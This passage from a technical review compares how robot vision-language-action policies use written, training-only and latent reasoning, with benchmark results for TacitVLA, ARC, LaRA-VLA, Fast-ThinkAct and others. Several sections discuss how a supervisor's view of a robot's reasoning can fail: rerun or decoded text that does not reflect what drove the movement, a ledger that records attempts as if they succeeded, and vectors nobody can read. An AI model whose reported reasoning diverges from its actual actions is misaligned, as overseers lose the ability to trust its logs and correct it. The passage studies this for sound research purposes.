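| Added training stage | Adjust bottle | Shake bottle | Move can to pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 34% | 9.1% |
| Human recordings only | 79% | 45% | 20% |
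| With one text embedding per recording | 85% | 39% | 19% |
| With one text embedding per phase | 90% | 54% | 26% |

Matching by phase gave the best result on every task. Across all three, it succeeded in 170 of 300 attempts, compared with 144 for the human recordings alone, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The evidence that the benefit carries over to new tasks is weaker. On the two tasks without matching recordings, it succeeded in 80 of 200 attempts, compared with 65, a difference that could be chance.

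Other versions, tested on the bottle task, succeeded 71% of the time when the policy received the same reasoning text as an input and 74% when it was trained to predict the text, both below the 79% for human recordings without any text. The benefit in Chen and colleagues' work came from predicting text, but their model started from a vision-language model that could already write. The policy in this experiment came from a network built to produce movements, which may learn less easily from text.

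It is less certain that the improvement comes from the reasoning in the text. When Li and colleagues matched the tokens to the task instruction instead, success fell to 58%, and they conclude that the content of the target matters. But all the recordings showed the same task, so the instruction probably gave every movement nearly the same target, which could lower success by itself. Matching by phase also tells the policy where one phase ends and the next begins. The experiments did not include a version with bare labels such as "grip" and "rotate", which would show whether the causal explanations add anything.

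Another limit, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that the robot can't work out a new plan in words when something unexpected happens, because its reasoning is only in the parameters. They have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

### What is left for the log

If a robot that was trained on reasoning but acts without it lowers a mug onto a person's hand, its log by default contains only the images, the instruction and the movements. An investigator may be able to get some text from the policy afterward, but what they can learn from it depends on how the developers trained the policy.

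With a dropout policy, the investigator can load the stored image, turn on the reasoning text and run the model again. The model might now write "There is a hand in the drawer. Stop" and stop the arm. This would show that the model can recognize the hand when it has to describe the scene, but not that it recognized the hand when it moved the arm, because the original run computed that movement directly from the image, without generating any text.

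On the physical arm, the same network apparently succeeded in 77.5% of attempts with its text on and 60.4% with it off, so it must act differently in the two modes in many situations. The text would be most misleading in those cases, since it would describe the better behavior. In LIBERO-90 the two modes succeeded about equally often, but they may still have moved the arm differently or for different reasons. An investigator can at least compare the new action with the recorded one. If they clearly differ, the text doesn't explain what the robot did.

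Turning off π0.5's text output changes the input to the part that computes the movements, which then receives the original command instead of the subtask. A subtask written afterward would show what the policy might have chosen to do next, but the robot would not have received it as an instruction.

ZR-0's text would have a closer link to the recorded movement. Given the same images and instruction, the backbone computes the same vectors that the action expert used as input, then generates its text from them. If the text mentions the hand, information about the hand was probably available to the action expert, but the text can't show that the action expert used it. Replacing the whole trace with gibberish would leave the movement unchanged, so the text can't be faithful in the sense that Foutter and colleagues define.

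Policies trained with other recipes may have no written reasoning to switch on. After reasoning pre-training, the model learns only actions during a long second stage, and it may lose some of its ability to generate text. A policy trained with Latent Semantic Scaffolding never learned to generate text. Only its projection head related its movements to sentences, and the developers discard that head before they train the policy on the robot.

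## Does reasoning help mainly by shaping what the model learns?

Experiments with training-only reasoning suggest that a policy can gain from learning to write text that it never writes while controlling the robot. Their results differ on how much the policy loses by leaving the text out, and most of the experiments changed several things at once. Lu and colleagues point out, for example, that Chen and colleagues' recipes also differed in their mix of training examples, that the π0.5 experiment switched off the subtask in a network that had learned to use it, and that ZR-0 was not compared with a version that reads its text. In October 2026, Lu and colleagues published a more tightly controlled comparison, built around a policy called TacitVLA.

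### Three policies and one attention mask

All the policies in the study have a backbone and an action expert. Each training example starts with the context, which contains the instruction, the camera images and the state of the robot. The reasoning text follows, and then a coded version of the recorded action. Training minimizes

L = L_flow + λ × L_text

L_flow is the action expert's error in reproducing the recorded movement. L_text is the backbone's error in predicting the reasoning text and the action codes, and λ is the weight on that error. The three policies differ as follows.

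- Explicit Reasoning trains on the whole sequence, and its action expert can read both the context and the reasoning text. On the robot it has to write the text before it can compute an action.
- TacitVLA trains on the same sequence with the same loss, but an attention mask hides the reasoning text from its action expert. The action therefore doesn't have to wait for the text.
- No Reasoning has the same architecture but trains without the reasoning text. It still learns to predict the action codes.

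Reasoning text can affect an action in two ways. Learning to predict the text changes the backbone's parameters, which changes the image and instruction vectors that the action expert reads. The action expert can also read the text itself. Explicit Reasoning can benefit from both, TacitVLA only from the change to the backbone, and No Reasoning from neither. The difference between TacitVLA and No Reasoning therefore measures what the policy gains from learning to predict the text, and the difference between Explicit Reasoning and TacitVLA measures what it gains from reading it.

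Lu and colleagues ran the comparison on four benchmarks. LIBERO-Plus disturbs familiar tabletop tasks. A driving benchmark uses 441 simulated scenes to test policies trained on 3.8 million annotated driving events. RMBench and RoboMME test whether a robot can remember what it has already done.

| Benchmark | No Reasoning | Explicit Reasoning | TacitVLA | Latency of Explicit Reasoning divided by TacitVLA's |
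|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, success | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% | 3.4 |
| Driving, scene score | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% | 2.1 |
| RMBench, success | 60.4% | 77.0% | 77.5% | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| RoboMME counting tasks, success | 79.0% | 86.7% | 89.5% | 1.7 |

TacitVLA scored about as well as Explicit Reasoning on all four, and its latency was within a few milliseconds of No Reasoning's. In LIBERO it met the 250 ms budget that Explicit Reasoning missed.

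### Text as memory

TacitVLA still writes text on the two memory benchmarks. In RMBench's Press Button task, the robot sees two numbers on the table. The first is how many times it has to press the left button, and the second is how many times it has to press the middle button. It then has to press the right button once to confirm. The scene looks the same after two presses as after one, so the robot can't tell from the current image how many presses remain.

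The policies keep count in a ledger, a written list of the subtasks so far. One call of TacitVLA then runs as follows.

1. The backbone reads the instruction, the images and the ledger.
2. The action expert computes an action chunk from them, and the robot starts to move.
3. During the movement, the backbone writes the current subtask, such as a press of the left button.
4. The program adds this entry to the ledger, and the next call reads it.

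Explicit Reasoning writes its entry before it computes the action, and the action expert reads the new entry as well as the old ones. TacitVLA's actions depend only on entries from earlier calls. Its latency is

latency = T_action + max(0, T_reason − T_exec)

where T_exec is the execution window. Writing delays the next action only if it takes longer than the movement. On the RoboMME counting tasks, an entry took 93 ms on average and the window lasted 800 ms, so TacitVLA had its action ready after 127 ms and Explicit Reasoning after 220 ms. No entry in either benchmark overran its window. A ledger with longer entries, or a robot with shorter chunks, could lose this advantage.

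On Press Button, No Reasoning succeeded in 7.7% of attempts, Explicit Reasoning in 73.3% and TacitVLA in 74.3%. The robot evidently needs the record of earlier presses, but it can act without waiting for the newest entry.

Press Button accounts for nearly all of the 17-point gain on RMBench. On the other three tasks, the policies scored within about a point of each other. Two of those tasks had success rates near the maximum, but the third, Battery Try, had plenty of room for improvement, and its success rate was 42% to 43% with or without reasoning. No Reasoning also lacked the ledger, so its low score on Press Button could come entirely from the missing memory. The RMBench results are therefore good evidence that the ledger helps, but weak evidence that learning to write reasoning improves a policy in any other way.

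The ledger is also a readable log, but it records what the robot attempted, not whether the attempt worked. In RoboMME, a failed grasp still leaves an entry. On Press Button, TacitVLA's final ledger listed the right number of presses in 99.7% of episodes, yet about a quarter of the episodes failed. In every failed episode, the ledger was correct and the number of physical presses was wrong, so someone reading only the ledger would conclude that the robot had succeeded.

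### The argument and its first premise

The case for leaving out the text has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Learning to write reasoning improves the representations from which the policy computes its actions.
2. An action computed from those representations does not need to read the reasoning text for the current step.
3. The policy can therefore act without writing the text first. If later calls need the text as memory, the policy can write it while the robot moves.

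LIBERO-Plus and the driving test support the first premise most clearly, because there the policies had no ledger and TacitVLA wrote nothing. It still beat No Reasoning by 5.3 points on LIBERO-Plus and 6.1 points in driving. Chen and colleagues had considered two other explanations for such gains, that text gives the model an easier path to learning the action and that writing it adds computation. Neither can explain TacitVLA's gain, because its action expert never saw the reasoning text, even in training, and the policy did no extra computation on the robot. The gain must therefore come through the backbone's parameters.

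Li and colleagues suggest that such training might help because recordings of robots usually pair a whole movement with one short instruction, without linking parts of the instruction to parts of the movement. A policy that learns from "put the mug in the drawer" has to infer that the recording contains a grasp, a lift and a release. Reasoning text supplies a separate description for each moment. In LIBERO, for example, the annotations state where each object is, whether the gripper holds it and what has to happen next.

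*Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) reports a similar gain. Training with reasoning raised success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 61.4%, even with the reasoning disabled on the robot.

These results don't show that the policy has to learn reasoning, because the annotations also contain a lot of plain description. A policy might gain as much from learning to name the objects and their positions. The tests of ERVLA's annotations suggest this, since descriptions of the movement raised success and plans or justifications alone did not. None of the three policies in the TacitVLA study learned from descriptions alone, so the study can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of description.

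The benefit also has exceptions, including Battery Try and the bottle task of Li and colleagues. In the bottle task, a policy that did not start from a language model did worse after learning to predict the reasoning text. The first premise is best supported for policies with a pretrained vision-language backbone and detailed annotations.

### Whether the action can do without the current text

Lu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the second premise. Explicit Reasoning generates its text from the same context that the action expert already reads, so the text adds computation but no new information. If the text says that the mug is above the drawer, the policy must have got this from the image. A well-trained backbone could encode the same fact in its vectors and pass it to the action expert without generating text.

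Reasoning adds no information to a policy's input, but the backbone may still need it to work out the right action in time, much as a person multiplying two large numbers usually needs paper. Two results suggest that policies sometimes do need to reason while controlling the robot. Chen and colleagues' policy lost about 17 points on the physical arm when it did not write its reasoning text. In *Latent Reasoning VLA*, success rose from 61.4% to 68.7% when the policy reasoned on the robot, although it did so in internal vectors instead of words.

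Both experiments switched off reasoning in a network that had learned to use it. Such a network may perform badly because a familiar input is missing, even if it could have learned to work without that input. TacitVLA avoids this problem because its action expert learns from the start to work without the text. Part of the loss in the two experiments could therefore come from removing the reasoning only after training.

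The tasks differed too. Chen and colleagues' tests on the arm included unfamiliar objects, while LIBERO-Plus only alters tasks that the policy trained on. In RMBench, each policy trained on 50 demonstrations of a single task and then attempted that task. The driving scenes are more varied, and TacitVLA kept up with Explicit Reasoning there, which is the best evidence that its success isn't limited to narrow sets of tasks. But the driving text is short and mostly concerns a few recurring situations, such as a slow truck ahead. No test in the study required an arm to find a kind of object it had never handled, and none of the four benchmarks uses a physical robot. The second premise is therefore much better supported for familiar tasks than for unfamiliar ones.

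Another doubt is whether the Explicit Reasoning policy used its text at all. If it had learned to ignore the text, the mask would have removed nothing the action expert was using, and TacitVLA would have matched it however useful the text might have been. This is a real possibility for LIBERO, because the policies learned from the annotations made for DeepThinkVLA, a policy that did about as well with gibberish as with correct reasoning. The comparison shows that access to this kind of text added little, but other text might still have helped.

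### Text that the action expert does read

In *PARC*, Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026) aimed to write reasoning that a policy would use. They first trained π0.5 with two existing kinds of text, the full trace from embodied chain-of-thought and a short subtask, and measured the action expert's attention, the weight it gives to each part of its input. In both cases, the action expert attended mostly to the images and gave the text little weight. The researchers suspect that the policy learns to write the text correctly but still computes its actions from the image, because plans, object lists and subtasks are often predictable from the image and the instruction.

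Their method, ARC, uses traces that connect the scene to the next action through the effect the action should have. Each trace has seven parts, shown here for the mug.

- State: the gripper holds the mug above the open drawer.
- Cause: the mug has to be inside the drawer, and it is still in the air.
- Consequence: if the gripper opens now, the mug will fall.
- Effect: the mug should come to rest on the bottom of the drawer.
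- Action: lower the mug.
- Avoid: don't hit the edge of the drawer.
- Completion: the task is not finished.

The researchers produced such traces for about 75,000 existing robot recordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro described each video and picked out important moments, and GPT-5.5 wrote a trace for each moment. After training on these traces, the action expert's attention to the text increased substantially, especially to the passages that link the present state, the intended effect and the action. Puthumanaillam and colleagues caution that attention alone doesn't establish that the text changes what the robot does.

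Their next finding shows why the caution was necessary. When they gave π0.5 a trace that contradicted the scene, its actions hardly changed, even after training on ARC traces. So they replaced about 5% of the training traces with false ones, such as an instruction not to grasp an object that the robot grasps in the recording. For these examples they added a penalty:

L_cf = average of max(0, m − d)²

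Here d is the average difference between the action predicted from the false trace and the recorded action, and m is a margin, set to 0.3. If the false trace is "do not grasp the mug" and the policy still predicts nearly the recorded grasp, d is small and the penalty is large. When d is 0.3 or more, the penalty is zero. The policy learns that its action should change when the trace contradicts it, but it doesn't learn which other action would be right, because the recordings contain no example of one.

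Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, a second model in the study, didn't need the penalty because its actions already differed under conflicting traces. The researchers link this to its larger language component, which has eight billion parameters compared with π0.5's two billion. If size is the reason, policies with larger backbones may ignore text less, and results from small policies may not carry over to large ones.

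With ARC, π0.5's success rate on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks, rose from 15.2% to 45.1% with vague instructions and from 28.1% to 45.0% with specific ones. On a physical arm, it rose by 82.2 points on tasks chosen to require reasoning, with three attempts at each. These gains seem to contradict the view that actions don't need to be conditioned on the current text.

But when ARC runs on the robot, a separate vision-language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, writes the traces from the instruction and the camera images, because the researchers found π0.5's language component less reliable at writing traces than at using them. Qwen is much larger than π0.5, so its traces may contain information that π0.5 could not have worked out itself. The results with vague instructions fit this explanation. π0.5 did much worse on vague instructions without ARC, but with ARC the wording made almost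 no difference, presumably because the larger model had filled in what the instruction left out.

The main comparisons also test ARC against the original models, which had neither extra training on traces nor help from a second model. The gains therefore combine the effects of learning from the traces and reading them. A fairer test of the second premise would hide ARC traces from the action expert during training, as TacitVLA does with its text, and compare that policy with one that reads them.

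ARC and TacitVLA are compatible if the value of reading a reasoning trace depends on which model wrote it. A policy gains little from reading text it could have written itself from the same image, at least on familiar tasks, but it may gain a lot from text written by a more capable model. In that case the developer can't leave the text out, but can still keep it from delaying the arm. ARC writes its traces in the background, about once a second in one demonstration, while the arm receives 15 commands a second. The researchers report that this adds about 10 ms to the control loop. As with Fast ECoT, the robot may act on outdated text, which they acknowledge matters most when the scene changes quickly.

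### Equal averages and unequal cases

TacitVLA's overall score on LIBERO-Plus was within a point of Explicit Reasoning's, but the two policies succeeded in different situations.

| Disturbance | No Reasoning | Explicit Reasoning | TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position of the robot | 59.7% | 71.1% | 69.9% |
| Camera | 41.0% | 51.5% | 42.2% |
| Sensor noise | 51.7% | 51.1% | 60.0% |

With a changed camera position, Explicit Reasoning scored more than ten points higher than No Reasoning, and TacitVLA scored about one point higher. With sensor noise, only TacitVLA improved on No Reasoning. Each row covers about 1,600 cases, and the researchers ran each case three times, so nine-point differences are far too large to come from chance in the test.

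They could still come from luck in training, because Lu and colleagues trained each policy only once per benchmark (on RoboMME, once for each of three values of λ). The RoboMME results give an idea of how much scores might vary between runs. Twelve of its tasks involve no reasoning text, so Explicit Reasoning and TacitVLA run the same way on them. Yet on the four of these tasks that test reference to earlier objects or events, Explicit Reasoning scored 27.7% and TacitVLA 37.8%. Reading text during the task can't explain that difference, which may be an accident of training or a side effect of how each policy learned the counting tasks.

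The average gain from reasoning is more reliable than these details, because both reasoning policies beat No Reasoning by five to six points on LIBERO-Plus and beat it again in driving. The camera result is still worth testing again, because Zawalski and colleagues also found that written reasoning helped more when they moved the camera. If the pattern is real, writing out the reasoning helps a policy cope with an unfamiliar view, and TacitVLA loses that benefit even though its average score doesn't show it.

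In driving, the scene scores were almost identical, but Explicit Reasoning caused a collision in 5.5% of drives, compared with 6.7% for TacitVLA and 6.9% for No Reasoning. Explicit Reasoning also drove 1.01 km per infraction, while the other two each drove 0.87 km. On these two safety measures, TacitVLA therefore showed little or no benefit from its reasoning training. However, when collisions that were not the car's fault are included, Explicit Reasoning had a higher collision rate than TacitVLA, 16.9% compared with 15.6%.

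With 441 scenes and three drives in each, the difference in at-fault collisions is about 16 out of 1,323 drives, which could be chance. By a standard sample-size calculation, reliably detecting a difference of that size would take roughly 6,000 independent drives per policy. The study is therefore too small to show whether TacitVLA is more dangerous or equally safe. Rarer events need even larger tests. A success rate on tabletop tasks is almost no evidence of whether two policies would react the same way to a hand in a drawer.

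### Accurate text that doesn't explain the action

TacitVLA can still produce text for a human reader. Lu and colleagues leave this use in driving to future work, but they generated such text for the examples in their appendix. In one failed LIBERO episode, the robot had to put a can of soup and a can of tomato sauce in a basket, but it picked up the soup and never put it down. After each action, the model generated text describing the arm, correctly, as holding the soup, but the text contained no clue to why the arm didn't let go.

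The text had no part in that decision. As with ZR-0, the text and the movement come from the same vectors, so they will often agree, but the text could contain a correct warning about a hand in the drawer and the arm could still go down. To find out why, an investigator would have to examine the vectors or change the image and rerun the policy.

Such text can still be useful because it describes the image the policy used to compute the action, so a reader doesn't have to allow for the trace being out of date. A separate monitor could also read the text and stop the arm in response to a warning, even if the policy never read it.

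Writing a full trace on every call in LIBERO would raise TacitVLA's latency from 147 ms to about 240 ms, according to the formula for deferred writing, because writing takes some 90 ms longer than the movement. This is still less than half of Explicit Reasoning's latency. But a warning written this way would be ready only after the arm had carried out the chunk of actions it warned about.

The ledger gives a supervisor more influence because later actions depend on it. Deleting an entry for a button press would probably make the robot press the button again, though the researchers did not try this. A developer could let the backbone add warnings to the ledger as well as subtasks, so that a hand noticed during one chunk could affect the next. The policy would need training examples in which the arm stops in response to such an entry. It would then also stop when an entry wrongly reported a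 hand. Puthumanaillam and colleagues list acting on mistaken text as a limitation of ARC. If the gripper blocks the camera's view, the model that writes the traces may mistake a failed grasp for a completed one, and the robot will carry on from there.

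## Reasoning in internal vectors instead of words

TacitVLA learns from written reasoning but generates none while controlling the robot. Other developers want the policy to keep reasoning during control without the delay of writing it out. In latent reasoning, the policy works through intermediate steps before it acts, using continuous vectors instead of words. It computes these vectors from the current scene while the robot runs and uses them to choose its action.

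If the robot with the mug reasons in internal vectors, a hand in the drawer can change those vectors and, through them, the movement. It matters to a supervisor whether anyone can turn the vectors back into words, and whether those words are related to the movement.

### Skipping the choice of a word

For each token it writes, a language model turns a hidden vector into a probability for every possible token, picks one and feeds it back in. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) skipped picking a token and fed the hidden vector back in directly. The vector can represent several possible continuations, so the model doesn't have to commit to one as it does when it picks a word. *Latent Reasoning VLA* credits this approach with a richer internal search and a better balance between accuracy and computation than written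 reasoning.

Producing an internal vector still takes about as much computation as writing a token, so the policy saves time by needing far fewer steps. Written traces can run to hundreds of tokens, while the robot policies described here use between two and about twenty vectors.

The thinking tokens that lowered success in Chen and colleagues' test also added computation without words, but training gave the model no target for that computation. Latent reasoning methods supply one, such as a written trace or a future camera image. Unlike training-only reasoning, they also add computation on the robot.

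### Replacing the trace piece by piece

LaRA-VLA, the model in *Latent Reasoning VLA*, is trained in three stages. It first learns to write out its reasoning in three parts: the subtask, the bounding box of the object to handle, and the arm's current movement. Training then removes the written parts one at a time.

1. The model learns to write all three parts. It also learns to predict the features of the next camera image and to output the action as coded tokens.
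2. One vector takes the place of the subtask, then a second takes the place of the bounding box, and finally a third takes the place of the movement.
3. An action expert takes over from the coded tokens. It computes smooth movements from the image, the instruction, the three vectors and the predicted image features.

The first stage minimizes

L = L_text + 0.1 × L_image + L_action

where the terms are the errors in the text, the predicted image features and the coded action. During the second stage, the text term shrinks to zero, which leaves

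L = 0.2 × L_image + L_action

From then on, nothing in training requires the first vector to represent the subtask, so the model can use it for anything that helps predict the next image or the action.

To check whether the vectors keep the original structure, the researchers plotted them and found that those for the subtask, the box and the movement form separate clusters, which they interpret as a division of labor. But vectors that always occupy three fixed positions might form three clusters even if their content were very different from the original text. It would be more telling to test whether the subtask vectors for "lower the mug" and "lift the mug" differ in the same way across many scenes.

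LaRA-VLA has no decoder that turns its vectors back into words, so a supervisor can't recover a trace from them. It also uses only one vector for each part of the trace. With more, the vectors tend to become alike, but the researchers acknowledge that one may be too few to express everything useful.

The project page of *Latent Reasoning VLA* gives the latency of its model, LaRA-VLA, as 135 ms "per rollout". A rollout usually means a whole attempt at a task, which takes many seconds, so the figure presumably refers to one call of the model. On the same A100 processor, embodied chain-of-thought took 4,434 ms and ThinkAct, a policy that writes long traces, took 7,513 ms. These figures imply a cut of 97% to 98%, more than the "up to 90%" that the researchers claim. But both slower policies have seven billion parameters and LaRA-VLA has four billion, so reasoning in vectors can't account for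 the whole difference. The researchers give no latency for LaRA-VLA reasoning in text, which would be the fairest comparison.

They did compare success with the reasoning on and off. The test used four SimplerEnv tasks, with 24 attempts at each.

| Task | Trained without reasoning | Trained with it, switched off | Trained with it, switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put spoon | 79.2% | 58.3% | 95.8% |
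| Put carrot | 37.5% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Stack block | 16.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| Put eggplant | 87.5% | 83.3% | 91.7% |
| Average | 55.2% | 61.4% | 68.7% |

The two gains in the average, of about six and seven points, are only six and seven more successes out of 96 attempts, and either could be chance. The effect also varied by task, as switching the reasoning on added nine successes with the spoon and lost six with the carrot.

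The choice of checkpoint matters about as much as the reasoning. In another test, the policy with its usual training averaged a 64.2% success rate across six checkpoints from late in training, so the 68.7% probably comes from one of the better checkpoints. Switching the reasoning off removed the predicted image features as well as the three vectors, so the last seven points, if real, are the combined effect of both.

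The difference was larger when the camera images were disturbed. With heavy noise in LIBERO, LaRA-VLA succeeded in 76.0% of attempts, compared with 55.7% for a policy without reasoning. But TacitVLA, which computes no reasoning before it acts, also gained under sensor noise, so LaRA-VLA's advantage could come from training alone.

### A teacher that writes and a student that doesn't

*Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a vision-language model with three billion parameters. One copy, the teacher, writes its reasoning as text, while the other, the student, reasons in six vectors. A third, much smaller network, the verbalizer, learns to turn the student's vectors into text.

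1. The teacher writes five traces for the same images and instruction. Each trace earns a reward, for example for how well the planned path of the gripper matches the recorded one.
2. The program keeps the trace with the highest reward, τ⁺, and the one with the lowest, τ⁻.
3. The student computes its six vectors, z, one after another.
4. The verbalizer reads the vectors and assigns a probability to each of the two traces.
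5. Training adjusts the student so that its vectors favor the better trace.

The loss for the last step is

L_verb = −log σ( β [ log( p(τ⁺|z) / p₀(τ⁺) ) − log( p(τ⁻|z) / p₀(τ⁻) ) ] )

Here p(τ|z) is the probability the verbalizer assigns to a trace given the vectors, and p₀(τ) is the probability it assigns without them. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. If the better trace is "the drawer is open, lower the mug" and the worse one is "the drawer is closed", the loss falls as the vectors make the first more likely and the second less likely. Dividing by p₀ prevents the student from being rewarded for text the verbalizer would have produced without the vectors.

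Two more losses teach the student to plan a path. One is the squared distance between the teacher's and the student's internal vectors at the point where each gives its answer:

L_distill = ‖h_teacher − h_student‖²

The other, L_ans, is the squared error in five points along the gripper's path through the image. The teacher writes these points in 60 to 70 tokens, while the student computes all five at once, at five extra positions after the six reasoning vectors. Training minimizes the sum of the three losses. The researchers then freeze the student and train an action model to turn its plan into movement.

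Fast-ThinkAct needs 805 ms per call, 89.3% less than the 7,513 ms of ThinkAct. That comparison is again between a small model and a large one. A version of ThinkAct with three billion parameters takes 5,674 ms, so the reduction at equal size is 86%. Success rates also rose, from 83.1% to 89.7% on LIBERO and from 64.7% to 68.7% on SimplerEnv's Google tasks. Still, 805 ms is more than three times the 250 ms window that Lu and colleagues had in LIBERO. A robot with this policy would need longer action chunks or a faster controller running alongside it.

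### Words from one set of vectors, movement from another

A supervisor can recover words from Fast-ThinkAct by running the verbalizer, an optional component for interpretability. The robot needs only the student and the action model to move, so running the verbalizer need not delay the arm. The program could also store the six vectors at every call and decode them only after an accident. The text would then come from the original run, whereas with a dropout policy an investigator has to run the model again in a different mode.

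The decoded words may not reflect the information that guides the movement, because the verbalizer reads the six reasoning vectors while the action model reads stored vectors from the five path positions. The path positions can draw on the reasoning vectors, but some information may be lost between them. If the information about a hand in the drawer were lost, the verbalizer would correctly write "there is a hand in the drawer" while the arm kept going down.

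The verbalizer can also misreport the vectors it reads. It is a language model trained on the teacher's traces, so when the vectors lack some information, it may write whatever the teacher usually wrote. If most drawers in those traces were empty, it might write "the drawer is empty" even if the vectors held nothing about the drawer's contents. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes produces "plausible but inaccurate descriptions", but point out that these mistakes can't affect the robot because the verbalizer plays no part in choosing the action. An investigator could therefore read false decoded reasoning from a robot that is moving perfectly well.

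The published examples of decoded text don't show whether the text describes what caused a movement. They only allow comparison with the facts and with the teacher's text. In one example, which asks whether a room is on the ground floor, the teacher reasons at length and gets it wrong, while the decoded text mentions the view from the window and gets it right. In another, both texts correctly describe a robot lifting a glass, and the decoded one is shorter. To test whether the text matches the cause, a researcher could edit the six vectors until the decoded text changed from "the drawer is empty" to "there is a hand in the drawer", and then check whether the planned path and the arm's movement changed too. Huang and colleagues report no test of this kind.

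The results also suggest that a developer who cares only about how well the robot arm performs has a weak incentive to keep the vectors readable. Without L_verb, average success on three robot benchmarks fell only from 68.2% to 66.9%. The drop was larger on tests where the model answers questions about scenes and plans, with the average score falling from 52.8 to 48.5.

### Predicting the next few moments

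Vectors can also encode predictions about the future. *LaST0* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to predict the future camera image, the 3D shape of the scene and the state of the robot. In the main tests, it predicts each of these at four future moments, with one vector per prediction, so its reasoning consists of twelve vectors.

The targets come from the recordings. For each future moment, an existing image network turns the recorded camera picture into a set of features, and the program averages them into a single vector. A second network does the same for the 3D points, and a third component encodes the robot's state. Training then minimizes

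L = sum of [ 1 − cos(ẑᵢ, zᵢ) ]

where ẑᵢ is a predicted vector and zᵢ is the vector from the recording. On the robot, the model has no access to the future and generates the twelve vectors one after another. LaST0 also splits the work between a slow and a fast part. The slow part renews the vectors at every fourth step, and the fast part computes each action from them and from a fresh image.

On ten simulated tasks, LaST0 succeeded in 82% of attempts with the vectors and 68% without them. The version without vectors apparently never learned to predict the future, so the 14-point difference combines the benefit of the training with the benefit of having the predictions when the robot acts. Separating the two would require a policy that learned the predictions but didn't compute them before acting, as in the TacitVLA study. With any one of the three forms alone, LaST0 succeeded in 74% to 76%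 of simulated attempts. Using more than one vector per form or looking more than four moments ahead brought no significant gain. On six tasks with physical arms, LaST0 succeeded in 72% of attempts and π0.5 in 59%.

LaST0 made 15.4 decisions per second on an RTX 4090, which the researchers describe as 14 times as fast as earlier policies with explicit reasoning. That figure comes from a comparison with CoT-VLA, which generates an image of the future before it acts. The speed-up therefore reflects the time needed to generate an image, and writing out reasoning as text may take more or less time.

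LaST0 doesn't reason in words, so a supervisor can't recover any. Its vectors do have a fixed meaning, because each one should match what a known network would compute from a real scene. An engineer could store a predicted vector and compare it with the one computed from the scene a moment later. A poor match would show that something unexpected had happened, but not what it was. The engineer could also search a collection of images for the one whose vector is closest to the prediction, which would give a rough picture of what the policy predicted. Both methods are limited because each vector averages over the whole image, so something small, such as a hand at the edge of the drawer, may hardly change it.

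### Is language too coarse for control?

Researchers also have reasons other than speed for moving away from reasoning in words. Liu and colleagues regard language as a bottleneck because many physical details are hard to put into words. For example, a person can lower a mug gently without being able to say how much force each finger applies. The LaRA-VLA paper adds that tokens are discrete, while perception and movement are continuous. It argues that written reasoning helps because it breaks a problem into steps, and that these steps don't have to be in a language.

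Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that a sentence gives little information about which movement is right at a given moment. "Lower the mug into the drawer" applies for several seconds, during which the policy may compute ten or more action chunks. They also consider language a poor way to convey exact positions and dynamics.

These arguments apply best to plans and subtasks. Embodied chain-of-thought can also include, at every step, where the gripper is and which way it should move, and this kind of text helped most in the tests of ERVLA. OpenVLA outputs its whole action as tokens, so discrete tokens can describe a movement quite finely. A policy that uses its text as input also still has the camera image, so the text doesn't have to provide all the geometric information.

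Fast-ThinkAct offers a fairly direct comparison of reasoning in words and in vectors, because its teacher and student started from the same model, though they were trained with different losses. A robot policy built on the teacher, which writes its reasoning, averaged 67.2% on the three robot benchmarks, and one built on the student averaged 68.2%. If words were badly unsuited to control, the teacher should have done much worse. For this policy, writing out the reasoning added a great deal of time but lowered the success rate only slightly.

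The argument that words are too coarse also applies only to controlling the arm. A supervisor doesn't need to know the force on each finger, and a coarse statement such as "There is a hand in the drawer" is enough.

### Thoughts that another copy of the model can use

Wu and colleagues accept that language has advantages beyond being readable, since one person can check another's written reasoning and build on it. They want vectors that are similarly "shareable" and "verifiable", but by another model rather than a person. Their policy, built on π0.5, reasons in at most two vectors, which they call continuous thoughts.

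1. The model computes the thoughts from the image and the instruction, one after the other.
2. An encoder compresses each thought into a code of 128 numbers. Training pushes the codes toward a standard bell-curve distribution, so that different copies of the model use the same range of values.
3. A decoder expands the codes into vectors again, and the policy computes 16 actions from them in four blocks of four.
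4. During training, a second copy of the model receives the same codes, expands them with its own decoder and predicts the same actions.

The whole loss is

L = L_flow + L_code + 0.1 × L_verify

L_flow measures the policy's error in the movement, and L_verify measures the second copy's. The thoughts count as verified when L_verify is small. L_code keeps the codes accurate and in the right range.

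The second copy's parameters are a running average of the policy's own, with the current values contributing 0.6% at each training step, so it is in effect the same model from a few hundred steps earlier. If the policy developed a code that only it could read, the copy would soon be able to read it too. The copy also receives the image and the instruction, so it may predict the action well with little help from the thoughts. A low error shows that the copy can act when given the thoughts, but showing that they helped would require measuring its error without them.

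Wu and colleagues provide evidence that the check makes the thoughts more useful to the policy itself. They used LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes the appearance or position of objects, the wording of the instruction, or the task. Every version made 800 attempts for each kind of change.

| Version | Changed position | Changed task | Average over all four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 39.3% | 37.1% | 64.0% |
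| Without the second copy | 32.4% | 28.1% | 60.5% |
| Without the compressed codes | 30.2% | 24.9% | 59.2% |
| Without any thoughts | 32.5% | 28.6% | 60.6% |

Without the second copy, the policy did no better than one with no thoughts. Extra vectors alone evidently aren't enough, which agrees with the poor results of thinking tokens. The gain appeared when the robot had to aim at a new place or pursue a new goal. When the objects or wording changed, all versions did about equally well.

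The researchers also report relative gains over π0.5 of 40.4% and 26.3% on two physical robots. The average share of subtasks completed rose from about 49% to 69% on the first robot and from about 59% to 75% on the second. Each task on the first robot had only ten attempts.

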